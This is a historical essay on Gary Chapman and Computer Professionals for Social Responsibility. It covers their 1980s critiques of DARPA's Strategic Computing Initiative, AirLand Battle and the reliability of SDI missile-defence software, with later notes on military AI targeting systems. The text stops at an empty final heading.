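# Gary Chapman's 1980s critique of military computing and autonomous weapons

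## Gary Chapman, CPSR and the Pentagon's computing programmes of the 1980s

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was an American writer on technology policy and the first executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership organisation. From 1985 he publicly opposed the Pentagon's plans to put artificial intelligence into combat. He argued that battle is too chaotic and too poorly understood for anyone to automate its management, and that a machine with the power to kill is especially dangerous because nobody can punish it or hold it responsible. He also led CPSR during its campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme better known as "Star Wars", although colleagues who worked professionally on software made much of the technical case.

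### Chapman's route to CPSR

CPSR's newsletter introduced Chapman, who was not a computer scientist, to members in the winter of 1985 as a former soldier in the Army Special Forces (the "Green Berets"), where he had learned about many high-tech weapon systems. He then took a degree in political science at Occidental College in Los Angeles and began doctoral study at Stanford, where he worked on political philosophy, artificial intelligence and its military uses. Latella (2011), a friend whose memoir *Remembering Gary* reprints the notice, adds that Chapman's job in the Special Forces was to give medical help to the wounded.

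The New York Times obituary, *Gary Chapman, Internet Ethicist, Dies at 58* (2010), also calls him a medic and puts his service in the mid-1970s. Whether he served in Vietnam is unclear. A funeral notice from Dignity Memorial says he was a Green Beret there, while The Austin Chronicle uses the looser term "Vietnam-era". American combat troops had left Vietnam by spring 1973, so the obituary's date is hard to reconcile with service there.

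Severo Ornstein, the computer scientist who co-founded CPSR, had already settled on another candidate for the job when Chapman rang, according to the obituary in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main US computing society. Chapman insisted on an interview and won the board over. Ornstein later recalled that the hiring of a former Green Beret raised eyebrows among peace activists. But Chapman brought first-hand knowledge of soldiers and military thinking, which most CPSR members lacked. The members supplied the computer science, and Chapman helped them "articulate their concerns", in the words of his colleague Marc Rotenberg.

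He started on 1 January 1985 and stayed about six years, though sources differ by a year or so on the start and end dates, and some count from 1984, when he left Stanford. He then ran the 21st Century Project, which grew out of CPSR and sought peaceful and environmentally sound goals for American technology policy after the Cold War. It began in Boston in 1991 and later moved with him to the University of Texas at Austin, where he taught until his death.

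### An argument from expertise

CPSR began as an email discussion list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and at Stanford set up in October 1981, the date given in the Stanford University Libraries archive guide *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Its members feared that a computer fault might help to start a nuclear war. They named the organisation at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982 and registered it as a non-profit early in 1983. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) is the fullest history of these years and draws on the archives and on interviews with seven leading members.

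CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group against nuclear war, copying both its local chapters and its way of arguing. Programmers could speak with authority about how large computer systems fail, as doctors could about what a nuclear attack does to human bodies. Finn and DuPont write that CPSR stood out because it questioned whether the machinery was reliable, while other peace groups questioned the ethics of the arms race.

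Not all members were comfortable with this. Lucy Suchman, an early leader, repeatedly asked whether the group should call the militarisation of computing wrong or merely unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to keep to technical arguments, especially those about the limits of what computers can do. Smith's choice had an obvious weakness, since an objection that a system will not work loses its force once somebody builds one that does. But it suited an organisation whose members shared a profession and had no common politics. Members were also hard to dismiss because they were speaking against their own interest. Military money dominated American computer science at the time, and some members lost research opportunities by speaking out. One major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

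When CPSR registered, it published guidelines that made education its main work. As a non-profit, it could not introduce specific bills or lobby for them. So its members read the Pentagon's planning documents and wrote up what they found for newsletters, journals and the press.

### Two programmes with similar names

The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) was a plan to develop machine intelligence with military applications. It belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. The founding document, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The programme spent roughly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

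DARPA complained that military computers were rigid. The plan cites an automatic tracking radar used in a recent conflict. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in planes in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but the troops in the field could not enter it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA hoped that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field, would adapt faster because users could inspect and change the rules.

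The plan named three applications, which were to "pull" the underlying research along by demanding more than existing technology could deliver:

- An autonomous land vehicle would cross up to 50 km of open country on reconnaissance, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, planning its own route and recognising landmarks. DARPA reckoned that navigation alone would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the day averaged 2,000 rules and got through 50 to 100 a second.
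- A "pilot's associate" would talk with a combat pilot, watch over the aircraft's systems and take over routine chores.
- A battle management system, meaning a computer system that tracks forces, assesses the situation and recommends action, would serve a naval carrier group. It would guess at the enemy's intentions and rank the guesses, propose courses of action and simulate their outcomes. Once the commander had picked one, it would write and send out the operation plan.

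The carrier system left the decision to an officer, but the plan's introduction described future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attack missions as well as reconnaissance.

DARPA changed the programme almost at once. According to Roland's history of it, *Strategic Computing* (2002), the agency's director, Robert Cooper, began to say "Program" instead of "Initiative" in 1984, partly because "Initiative" invited Congress to ask for new results. That year DARPA also divided battle management into three projects, one of which served AirLand Battle, the Army's new fighting doctrine. Chapman later criticised the doctrine in detail in two newsletter articles.

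SDI was a separate programme, run by the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization rather than DARPA. Reagan launched it in a speech on 23 March 1983 to remove the threat of nuclear missiles by destroying them in flight. It was formally a research programme. The organisation's *Strategic Defense Initiative, 1989. Report to the Congress* (1989) describes the work as support for a later, informed decision on whether to deploy a defence at all.

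SDI also cost far more than the SCI. The original plan was for $26 billion over five years, more than forty times the SCI's five-year figure. Congress provided about half, a shortfall that the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wanted the programme built, criticised in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*. The administration kept asking for more. Robert Hale (1987) of the Congressional Budget Office told a House panel that the Pentagon's request for 1988 to 1992 came to about $37 billion. These sums did not cover the cost of a working shield, which estimates at the time put at $400 billion to $800 billion.

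| | Strategic Computing Initiative | Strategic Defense Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Public start | DARPA's plan, October 1983 | Reagan's speech, March 1983 |
| Run by | DARPA | Strategic Defense Initiative Organization |
| Aim | Machine intelligence for many military uses | Defence against nuclear missiles |
| Planned cost, first five years | About $600 million | $26 billion |

The SCI and SDI did overlap. DARPA's plan for the SCI listed missile defence among the possible uses of its technology and called it an extreme case, since the speed of an attack would probably force "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. Some critics concluded that the SCI was a front for SDI, and others that it was a thinly veiled scheme for "killer robots". Roland gives a less sinister account, in which DARPA presented the programme to each audience as whatever that audience wanted, whether an answer to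 Japanese competition, a revival of AI funding or a route to supercomputers, so that critics and supporters alike had only a partial view of it.

CPSR predates the SCI, although it is commonly described as a response to it. DARPA's plan for the SCI is dated 28 October 1983, and Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December. By then CPSR's mailing list was two years old and the group had been a registered non-profit for most of a year. Yet Schuler (2013), in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, the notice that announced the organisation's end, says CPSR started in 1981 to question the computerisation of war through the SCI. Duffy, a former board member, also links the first meetings to the SCI in the memoir *My remembrance of Gary Chapman*. The SCI gave the existing group a second target, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of it in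 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, before Chapman arrived.

### The campaigns under Chapman

SDI, known as "Star Wars", took up most of the public's attention in the mid-1980s, and CPSR devoted much of its effort to it. CPSR trained speakers, sent a slide show around the country and sold copies of the papers in which David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel, explained why he thought the system could not work. Latella credits Chapman in particular with keeping attention on the SCI while the argument over SDI overshadowed it.

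The work on civil liberties began more or less by accident. Chapman recalled in 1987 that he and Ornstein had wanted some variety in the newsletter and that good articles on the subject kept coming in. CPSR's main target became the FBI's plan to expand the National Crime Information Center, a central database of crime records. CPSR objected on privacy grounds and also applied its older argument about reliability, warning that bad records would point the police at the wrong people. Its 1988 report led the FBI to drop a proposed tracking feature, though not the database itself. The feature would have let the FBI follow the movements of individuals, including people who had not been charged with a crime. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president, wrote in 1991 that the report had received public credit for the FBI's decision. Some later accounts claim more for the report than Roberts did.

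CPSR also campaigned over Sematech, a semiconductor consortium in Texas that the Pentagon partly funded, and got it to consult environmental groups and trade unions. Other members worked on computers in the workplace, and from 1987 CPSR sponsored a conference on the social effects of advanced computing.

CPSR's membership peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100 people in 21 chapters, which was small for the attention it attracted. As the Cold War wound down, the argument about military software lost its urgency, foundation funding dwindled, and by 1991 about a thousand members had left. When Chapman left, CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately. A $275,000 gift from the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for online rights, probably saved CPSR from collapse, but the money was for civil liberties work.

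That work changed the organisation's methods. Under Rotenberg, its Washington office lobbied officials directly and often successfully, a sharp departure from the original rule about education. Two of the early leaders thought that CPSR had moved outside its expertise. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, complained in 1991 that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and making legal and social arguments. Ornstein agreed that the members' expertise gave them no special standing on such questions. CPSR lasted until 2013. In May of that year it announced its final award, which went to Chapman, who had died in December 2010.

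### *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*

Chapman and David Bellin edited the fullest statement of the group's case, *Computers in battle, will they work?* (1987). The 362-page book surveys the computerised weapons that the United States had or planned, and focuses mostly on those its authors thought dangerous or badly conceived. RISKS Digest (1987), an online forum on computer failures, listed the book's eleven chapters when it came out that October.

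Ornstein opens with an overview, and the historian Paul Edwards then describes the long association between computers and weapons. Chapman's chapter covers the new generation of high-technology arms. Alan Borning writes about computer failure and nuclear war, Roberts and Steve Berlin about SDI, and Jonathan Jacky about the SCI. Parnas discusses how far anyone can trust the software in weapons, and Tom Athanasiou discusses AI as a military technology. The last three chapters move on from the question in the subtitle. Lenny Siegel and John Markoff write about high technology and a divided economy, Clark Thomborson about the effect of military funding on university computer science, and John Ladd about the philosophy of means and ends in war.

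Two years later, in *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, Jacky (1989) answered a request on an internet discussion group for reading on computers and weapons. He recommended the book as the most comprehensive review available but called it "quite partisan". He warned that many readers of a military forum might find it too political, and that it gave no detailed technical account of weapons already in service. He defended its research, saying that the book cited technical papers as well as polemics from the other side, and that Borning's chapter alone had more than 140 references, collected over about five years.

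Jacky acknowledged that he was hardly a neutral judge, since he had written one of the chapters. His later description of that chapter supports the word "partisan". In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) says he reported on the "blustering responses" of the SCI's defenders in the Pentagon and the "evasions" of its apologists among computer scientists. The book also found admirers outside CPSR. According to Latella, the National Computer Press Association named it the best computer book of the year.

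## Can computers manage a battle? Chapman against the Strategic Computing Initiative

Chapman made his case against automated command in a two-part study of AirLand Battle, published in the CPSR newsletter in fall 1985 and winter 1986. The US Army had adopted the doctrine in 1982 as a way to beat a larger Soviet force in Europe. Units would move quickly, act on their own initiative and strike enemy reserves far behind the front. Chapman's argument starts from the fact that this works only if commanders know where the enemy is and can act on that information before it is out of date.

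### From a fast doctrine to an automated one

The Army's planners had settled on information as the advantage an outnumbered army needs. Chapman thought their articles read like advertisements for business computers, which promised small companies the competitive edge of large ones without extra capital or staff. He called their new phrase, "battle management", an oxymoron.

Latella reprints long extracts from the second article, in which Chapman explains why he expected the plan to fail. Sensors gathered more data than a headquarters could read, so the Army turned to AI to sift it. One example was automatic target recognition, software for picking out tanks and other targets in sensor images. Chapman objected that such proposals depended on a series of "ifs", each of which had to come true before the next one mattered. Such a process can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable.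 If each of five steps works nine times in ten and the errors are independent, the whole process works only about six times in ten.

Brian McCune, an AI researcher, had written that AI systems, unlike humans, "are good at handling the myriad details of complex situations", and had given military settings as an example. Chapman's main point was that most AI researchers had found the opposite. They had built working systems only where the variables stayed within a well-understood range. One commercial success of the time, an expert system that configured computer orders, used a complete list of parts and how they fitted together. A commander has no such list for a battle, and the enemy tries to act in ways that a list would not include.

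Chapman then quoted Alan Perlis, a pioneer of programming languages, as saying that good work in AI automates what people already know how to do, not what they would like to know how to do. Chapman thought war belonged in the second category. Cadets at West Point learn that no battle plan survives contact with the enemy, but he thought they forgot this when they left. "Automating our ignorance of how to cope with war will produce only more disaster," he concluded. He expected the new systems to make war more confused and more destructive, and to turn most soldiers into "bystanders or casualties".

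The weakest part of the article is a joke about General Electric, whose researchers were working on a battle management system that could cope with missing or contradictory information. Chapman wrote that a computer that could produce useful analyses from missing information would "truly be a marvel". But AI researchers had been building programs that reasoned from uncertain evidence since the 1970s, usually by attaching a degree of confidence to each conclusion. Human commanders also work with missing information all the time. The joke doesn't show that machines would handle the gaps worse than people do, which is what Chapman needed to show.

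### The evidence from Vietnam

Chapman's historical example was Vietnam, where the United States had scattered electronic sensors to detect enemy movement and used computers to analyse the signals. He reported an argument that both the sensors and the programs were unreliable, and that this contributed significantly to the scale of the bombing. By his figure, the United States dropped three times the tonnage of bombs on Southeast Asia that all powers dropped in the whole of the Second World War.

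The tonnage is poor evidence for the claim about sensors. The sensor network mainly covered the supply trails through Laos, while a large share of the bombs fell on South Vietnam. Bad sensors could send aircraft to empty jungle, but the total tonnage also depended on the length of the war and on bombing policy, which sensor errors don't explain.

He also cited wartime studies from the National War College suggesting that crews who routinely bombed from very high altitude, identifying targets only by coordinates and electronic information, tended towards "over-killing". The studies concluded that people who kill remotely, with little or no contact with their victims, are much more willing to call in heavy firepower. This claim is about human behaviour, so it would apply even if the sensors and software worked perfectly.

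### A more general objection

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had already criticised the SCI in their 1984 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that a computer system embodies its designers' assumptions about the circumstances it will meet, and may act inappropriately in situations the designers had not foreseen. An expert system has the same weakness, because its rules come from experience of past cases. Faster hardware and more rules do not remove the problem, since nobody can test a system against a situation that nobody has thought of.

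The *Bulletin* article's objection overlaps with Chapman's, but different kinds of progress would weaken each. Chapman argued that people understand war too poorly to automate it, so a better theory of war would weaken his case. It would weaken the *Bulletin* article's case less, because a good theory can still leave out the one circumstance that matters in a particular battle. Officers misjudge new situations too, which counts against both objections, but they can notice that something looks odd and draw on a lifetime of knowledge from outside the job, while an expert system of the 1980s had only its rules.

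### The case for computers in command

DARPA started from almost the same premise as its critics. Its 1983 plan argued that faster weapons were speeding up battles while combat situations were becoming harder to predict. CPSR saw this unpredictability as a reason to keep computers away from decisions, while DARPA saw it as a reason to build more flexible computers.

Its defenders also had a good practical argument. A headquarters that receives more reports than it can read ignores most of them. Since DARPA's carrier system left the choice to the commander, the fair comparison was between an overloaded staff and the same staff with the system's help. Chapman's article is least convincing on this point, because he often wrote as if the machine would fight the battle alone.

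*Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, defends AirLand Battle as a sound answer to the central strategic problem of the day, containing Soviet military power. An army that could not match the Warsaw Pact tank for tank had to see further and react sooner. The Army also said that high-technology conventional weapons would make nuclear war less likely. Peace Magazine's *What's AirLand Battle?* (1986) disputed this, arguing that nuclear weapons were an integral part of the doctrine.

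The Pentagon was already spending heavily on command systems outside DARPA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985) put the 1985 budget of the Air Force division that developed them at just over $3 billion, more than double its 1979 level. One of the division's projects was JSTARS, an airborne radar for tracking ground vehicles, which the magazine called a "tactical battle management system".

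The promise of new money strongly influenced how computer scientists responded to the SCI. Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme describes a profession that doubted DARPA's claims but welcomed its funding. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition raised the programme's standing inside the Pentagon. Officers read the same plan as the activists and liked the "walking war machines" that both groups saw in it.

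The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the SCI's three applications in December 1984 and proposed others, including logistics and war simulation. But two members of its panel dissented. Frederick Brooks had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett had helped build the SAGE air defence system. Both doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA believed. Everett thought the military needed computing power less than a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve". Brooks feared that a generation of bright young scientists would waste its time on real problems that could not yet be solved, or on toy problems too abstract to matter. Everett's complaint is close to Perlis's rule, and he made it about a year before Chapman's second article.

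### What the SCI delivered

The autonomous land vehicle was the clearest early test of whether AI could work outside a laboratory. In May 1985 it drove 1,016 metres along a paved road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. In November it passed a harder trial that required speeds of up to 10 km/h on the straight and included a sharp curve and a T-junction.

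The trouble began with ordinary changes in the road. Roland and Shiman describe a vision system that behaved differently from month to month, and even from one test to the next. Dirt on the tarmac confused it, as did tree shadows and asphalt patches. In autumn the low sun glittered off polished pebbles in the surface. The engineers found that no single method of following a road would do:

- The first program worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes concluded that the road had folded back under itself.
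- A second was fast but relied on flat ground.
- A third coped with hills but not with curves.
- A fourth handled the curves but ran too slowly for the vehicle's computers.

This supports Chapman's point about constrained variables better than anything in his own article. The vehicle faced too many variables even on a test track in Colorado, where nobody was shooting at it or trying to deceive it. DARPA eventually cancelled the project, which had come nowhere near the planned speed of 60 km/h across open country. A sister project at Carnegie Mellon University continued, and by 2002 its vehicles far outperformed any that had existed when the SCI began.

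The pilot's associate got further. In March 1988 Lockheed showed a version in a cockpit simulator that could deal with a stuck fuel valve, draw up a new mission plan and advise on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute flight. The developers expected faster computers to close the gap, and the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* argues that computing did advance about as quickly as they had hoped. The Air Force was pleased enough to plan to use it in aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that the system would never be finished.

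Battle management, the application Chapman thought least plausible, did best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, DARPA and the Navy installed an expert system called FRESH, which monitored the readiness of ships and helped assign them to tasks. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely. A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The Navy found it useful, although it could not keep up with events in real time and its developers at Carnegie Mellon, who had no security clearance, had to guess what the Navy's data looked like and test the program on false data.

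The Army's version was more ambitious. DARPA wanted its AirLand Battle project to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. One prototype won enthusiastic reviews from an infantry division at Fort Lewis, Washington. Roland and Shiman judge battle management a success, but they credit it with two expert systems for the Navy and mention none for the Army.

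Chapman's principle helps to explain these results. Assigning ships is complicated, but the variables are known. The Navy knows which ships it has and what is wrong with them, and no one is hiding this information from it. DARPA's original plan had also called for a system that would guess the enemy's intentions, which is a much less constrained problem, but the systems the Navy kept were for planning and analysis. Chapman was right about where AI would work, but he mistakenly treated "battle management" as a single impossible task, when much of a headquarters' work is making schedules and lists.

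Budgets and management affected the outcome as well as technology. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 left the land vehicle and battle management projects without the parallel computers they were supposed to get. Managers kept changing, and DARPA never found a reliable way to fit the separate pieces of research together. Roland and Shiman conclude that the SCI "failed for want of connection". Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals, but expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. DARPA quietly turned from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

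The figure of about $1 billion for the SCI's total cost comes from documents that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. It is unclear from them whether the figures record money spent or money committed. The documents also leave out secret funds, although a former DARPA manager estimated that about as much secret money left the programme as entered it.

### The Gulf War

AirLand Battle was tested in 1991 against Iraq and never used against the Soviet army. That February, before the ground offensive, the Los Angeles Times' *AirLand Battle* reported that General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was describing the coming stage as another phase of the AirLand battle. The offensive lasted about 100 hours and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

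The result counts against the idea that a fast doctrine that relied heavily on information would collapse in combat. Two prototype JSTARS aircraft tracked Iraqi vehicles across the desert and reported what they saw, much as the planners of 1985 had hoped. But people read the radar and ran the battle, so the war was a poor test of machine judgement, though a good one of sensors and communications. It also took place in open desert, after weeks of bombing, against an opponent that could do little to blind American sensors.

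DART, a logistics program that grew out of the SCI, is said to have helped the American war effort enough to justify everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without an accounting to support it. Even if the claim is true, DART planned the loading and movement of supplies, which is again a problem with known variables.

Precision weapons had a mixed record. One or two laser-guided bombs could destroy a target that had once taken dozens of bombs, which weakens Chapman's prediction that high technology would make war "maximally destructive". Yet guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions that American aircraft used, and Congress's auditors reported in 1997 that cloud, smoke and even humidity seriously degraded the sensors that aimed them.

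### Battle management since 2024

The argument for automation has hardly changed since Chapman wrote. The Nation's *The Pentagon's Next Project* describes the claim that battles may soon unfold in hours or minutes and produce so much data that only advanced computers could process it in time for a decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this faith in computers to the 1950s, when large-scale computing encouraged armies and other organisations to look for general laws behind complex events and to manage by processing data. Chapman had similarly complained about the "managerial revolution" reaching the Army. But the technology has changed a great deal, and parts of his case no longer hold as a result.

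Chapman's claim that AI works only where people already understand the problem fairly described expert systems. It does not hold for machine learning, because a program can now learn from examples to recognise a tank without anyone writing down how to do it. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff to find and choose targets. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the output of the targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025.

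Software can also draft plans, which was the harder half of DARPA's original idea. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, a program produced courses of action in seconds while human staff took many minutes, although the general who described the trial said that not all of the program's plans were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later trial in the same series, the best software produced workable plans more often than the human planners did. Chapman's claim that a computer cannot produce useful analysis from incomplete information is no longer credible.

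The objection in the *Bulletin* article has held up better. A system that learns from examples can still fail on cases unlike any it has seen, and an enemy has every reason to create such cases. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that large language models are known to produce unreliable results. Models have improved quickly since then, so the warning is weak evidence of their present error rate. But exercises cannot establish how often they will fail in a war, because the people who design an exercise also choose its surprises.

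Chapman's point about remote killing did not depend on computers being weak. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that a check had found about one in ten entries were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

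If the officers' account is right, the human check that DARPA's defenders relied on in the 1980s had almost disappeared, because the software produced names faster than anyone could examine them. The officers also said that commanders had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so the software was not the only cause of the destruction. A more accurate system would have listed fewer wrong names, but it would not have changed that limit.

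## Software reliability, missile defence and accidental nuclear war

The case against SDI's software was narrower than Chapman's objection to automated command. It concerned the way programmers find and remove errors.

To judge by their subjects, Chapman's own writings on SDI dealt more with policy than programming. He published "The Politics of the Strategic Defense Initiative" in the CPSR newsletter in summer 1986. Two years later he and C. Johnson wrote about the American nuclear war plan and the National Test Bed, a computer network for simulating missile defences. He also contributed to the RISKS forum. *RISKS-1.46* (Neumann, 1986), an index to the forum's first volume, lists a message from him about the Pentagon panel that defended the software's feasibility and another about the physicist Freeman Dyson.

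Chapman's colleagues and allies made the technical argument. Jacky believes that his article in *The Atlantic* in June 1985 was the first in a popular publication to explain why software would be a serious problem for SDI. Parnas resigned from the advisory panel on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. According to Finn and DuPont, Steve Berlin, who wrote the SDI chapter of *Computers in Battle* with Eric Roberts, also objected on political grounds that the administration had developed the programme without consulting Congress or its own advisers on foreign policy and arms control.

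Parnas was a useful ally because he did not oppose military work. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described his resignation as the first known case of a scientist hired by the SDI organisation quitting. Other panel members thought he had been too hasty, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them.

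### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge behaves continuously, meaning a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can test it at a few points and infer what happens in between. That inference is unreliable for software, because one altered condition can send a program down a completely different path. Testing every path is also impractical. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a machine that tested a million a second would need about 36 years.

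Programmers cope by trial and error. They expect the first version to be wrong, and companies release a program once the discovery of new errors has slowed to a rate that managers can accept. More errors turn up in use. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He argued that missile defence ruled out this process at every stage:

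1. **Nobody could specify the task.** A program that aims weapons must contain assumptions about how a target moves and how a warhead differs from a decoy. The Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack. It could also destroy or jam parts of the system, so the designers could not know which sensors, weapons and communication links would be available.
2. **Nobody could test the system under real conditions**, because that would take a nuclear attack.
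3. **Nobody could repair it in use.** The battle would be over too quickly for people to intervene, let alone rewrite a program.

Engineers often design systems to lose performance gradually when parts fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where designers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

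Parnas also considered techniques that might make the project feasible. He distrusted expert systems because their builders add a rule whenever the old ones fail, which makes the program's behaviour hard to predict. Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for a much larger program, the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines. But no proof can establish that a specification correctly describes what an enemy will do.

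Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence", that the system would work. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that in December he told a congressional committee the software would be open to catastrophic failure. By his argument, the shield might have worked perfectly, but nobody could have known this beforehand. That was enough to defeat Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", since no government would give up its missiles for a defence it could not trust.

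### The case that it could be done

Martin Moore, a software analyst at an Air Force base in Florida, pointed out that people already relied on systems they could not fully test. His example, published in *RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), was the equipment at Cape Canaveral that destroys errant missiles before they reach populated areas. Moore had written most of the software for its central computer. A full test would mean destroying a missile on purpose, yet he judged the risk of failure acceptably low. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a full test is always necessary, but a weaker one to Parnas, because the safety officers at Cape Canaveral know which missile is on the pad and where it should go, and nobody has designed it to deceive them.

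John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further in a message published in *RISKS-1.10* (Neumann, 1985), writing that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing and debugging a program for any particular task. He thought that if the physics allowed a good defence, dedicated programmers could write the software, probably with the help of computer-checked proofs. But debugging requires some way to find the bugs, which Parnas thought was impossible.

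Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, debated Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, at MIT in October 1985. Weizenbaum's objection went beyond software. McCarthy summarised it as a complaint that SDI sought a technological solution to a problem that people should solve morally. McCarthy replied that moral progress had been so slow that technology had usually solved such problems instead, citing contraception as an example.

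By then the panel had accepted much of what Parnas said. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August, reported in *RISKS-1.2* that they agreed with him that present methods could not produce the software for the design in the Fletcher Report, an earlier government study, and that AI, automatic programming and proofs together would not help. So they asked whether a different design would make the software easier to produce.

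The best technical reply to Parnas came from the panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary software was within reach of technology that "could be developed within the next several years". But the panel harshly criticised the contractors whose designs it had seen, because they had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an accessory that would take less than five per cent of the budget. The panel wanted the software problem to determine the design of the whole system.

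The panel proposed dividing the satellites into "battle groups" that could act largely on their own, with a central command keeping overall authority. The groups would not need to share a complete, constantly updated picture of every object in space, so two of them might sometimes shoot at the same warhead. The panel found that tight coordination to avoid such waste improved performance by only about 20 per cent, while making the system much harder to build and test.

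The panel also relied on loose coordination to answer doubts about testing. It conceded that only a war could test a defence at full scale, but said the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. People trusted the missiles because each one operated independently. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to do so in a war. If battle groups were similarly independent, tests of a few would show how all of them would perform. Engineers could also feed simulated attacks into the deployed system for years before anybody needed it.

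This reasoning fails if every group has the same flaw. Moore gave figures for this in *RISKS-1.10* after another contributor, Herb Lin, objected that Moore had considered only independent failures. Moore imagined 100 platforms and a fault, or an enemy trick, that had already disabled one of them. If the same cause had a 70 per cent chance of disabling each of the others, there was about an even chance that 30 or more would respond correctly. At 95 per cent, there was about an even chance that five or more would. Moore admitted that he had no idea how likely such shared failures were. Copies of one program are especially prone to them because they contain the same mistakes.

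### A partial defence

Many supporters of SDI did not expect a perfect shield. During the Reagan years, a bipartisan group led by William Perry, later Secretary of Defense, and Brent Scowcroft, twice national security adviser, described these supporters' reasons. Some wanted to use SDI as leverage in arms talks. Others wanted limited defences that would protect American missiles or deny Soviet planners certain kinds of attack.

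The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a defence would help to deter an attack if it could stop 30 per cent of the warheads in a massive Soviet strike. The other 70 per cent would still destroy the country, but a Soviet general planning to destroy American missiles in their silos could no longer be sure which would survive to retaliate. The Eastport panel likewise expected early versions to add to Soviet uncertainty rather than provide a "near-perfect" defence.

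This is a better argument than the promise of a shield, because it relies on the uncertainty that Parnas described. Soviet planners could not have tested the American system either, and could not have counted on a fault that its own builders had missed. But a government that adopts this argument must keep its nuclear missiles, and its opponent can respond by building more. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, insisted that the Eastport report dealt with technical and management questions and did not propose national policy.

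Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sided largely with the sceptics in 1988. It saw a "significant probability" that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. It also rejected the comparison SDI's supporters liked to make with the long-distance telephone network, because that network had become dependable only through long use and constant modification. In January 1990 AT&T's long-distance network failed. The company had put the same faulty program into 114 switching computers. When one restarted after a minor problem, its messages caused its neighbours to restart, and the trouble spread across the country for nine hours. The network was highly decentralised, but this did not prevent the failure because every switch had the same bug.

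The SDI organisation relied on simulation to answer its critics. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's auditors, put the cost of the National Test Bed at more than $900 million through 1993 and found that its purchase had not gone to plan. Simulation can reveal many errors, including timing faults that appear only under heavy load. But the programmers of both the simulated attack and the defence must guess what the enemy will do.

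### The clock error at Dhahran

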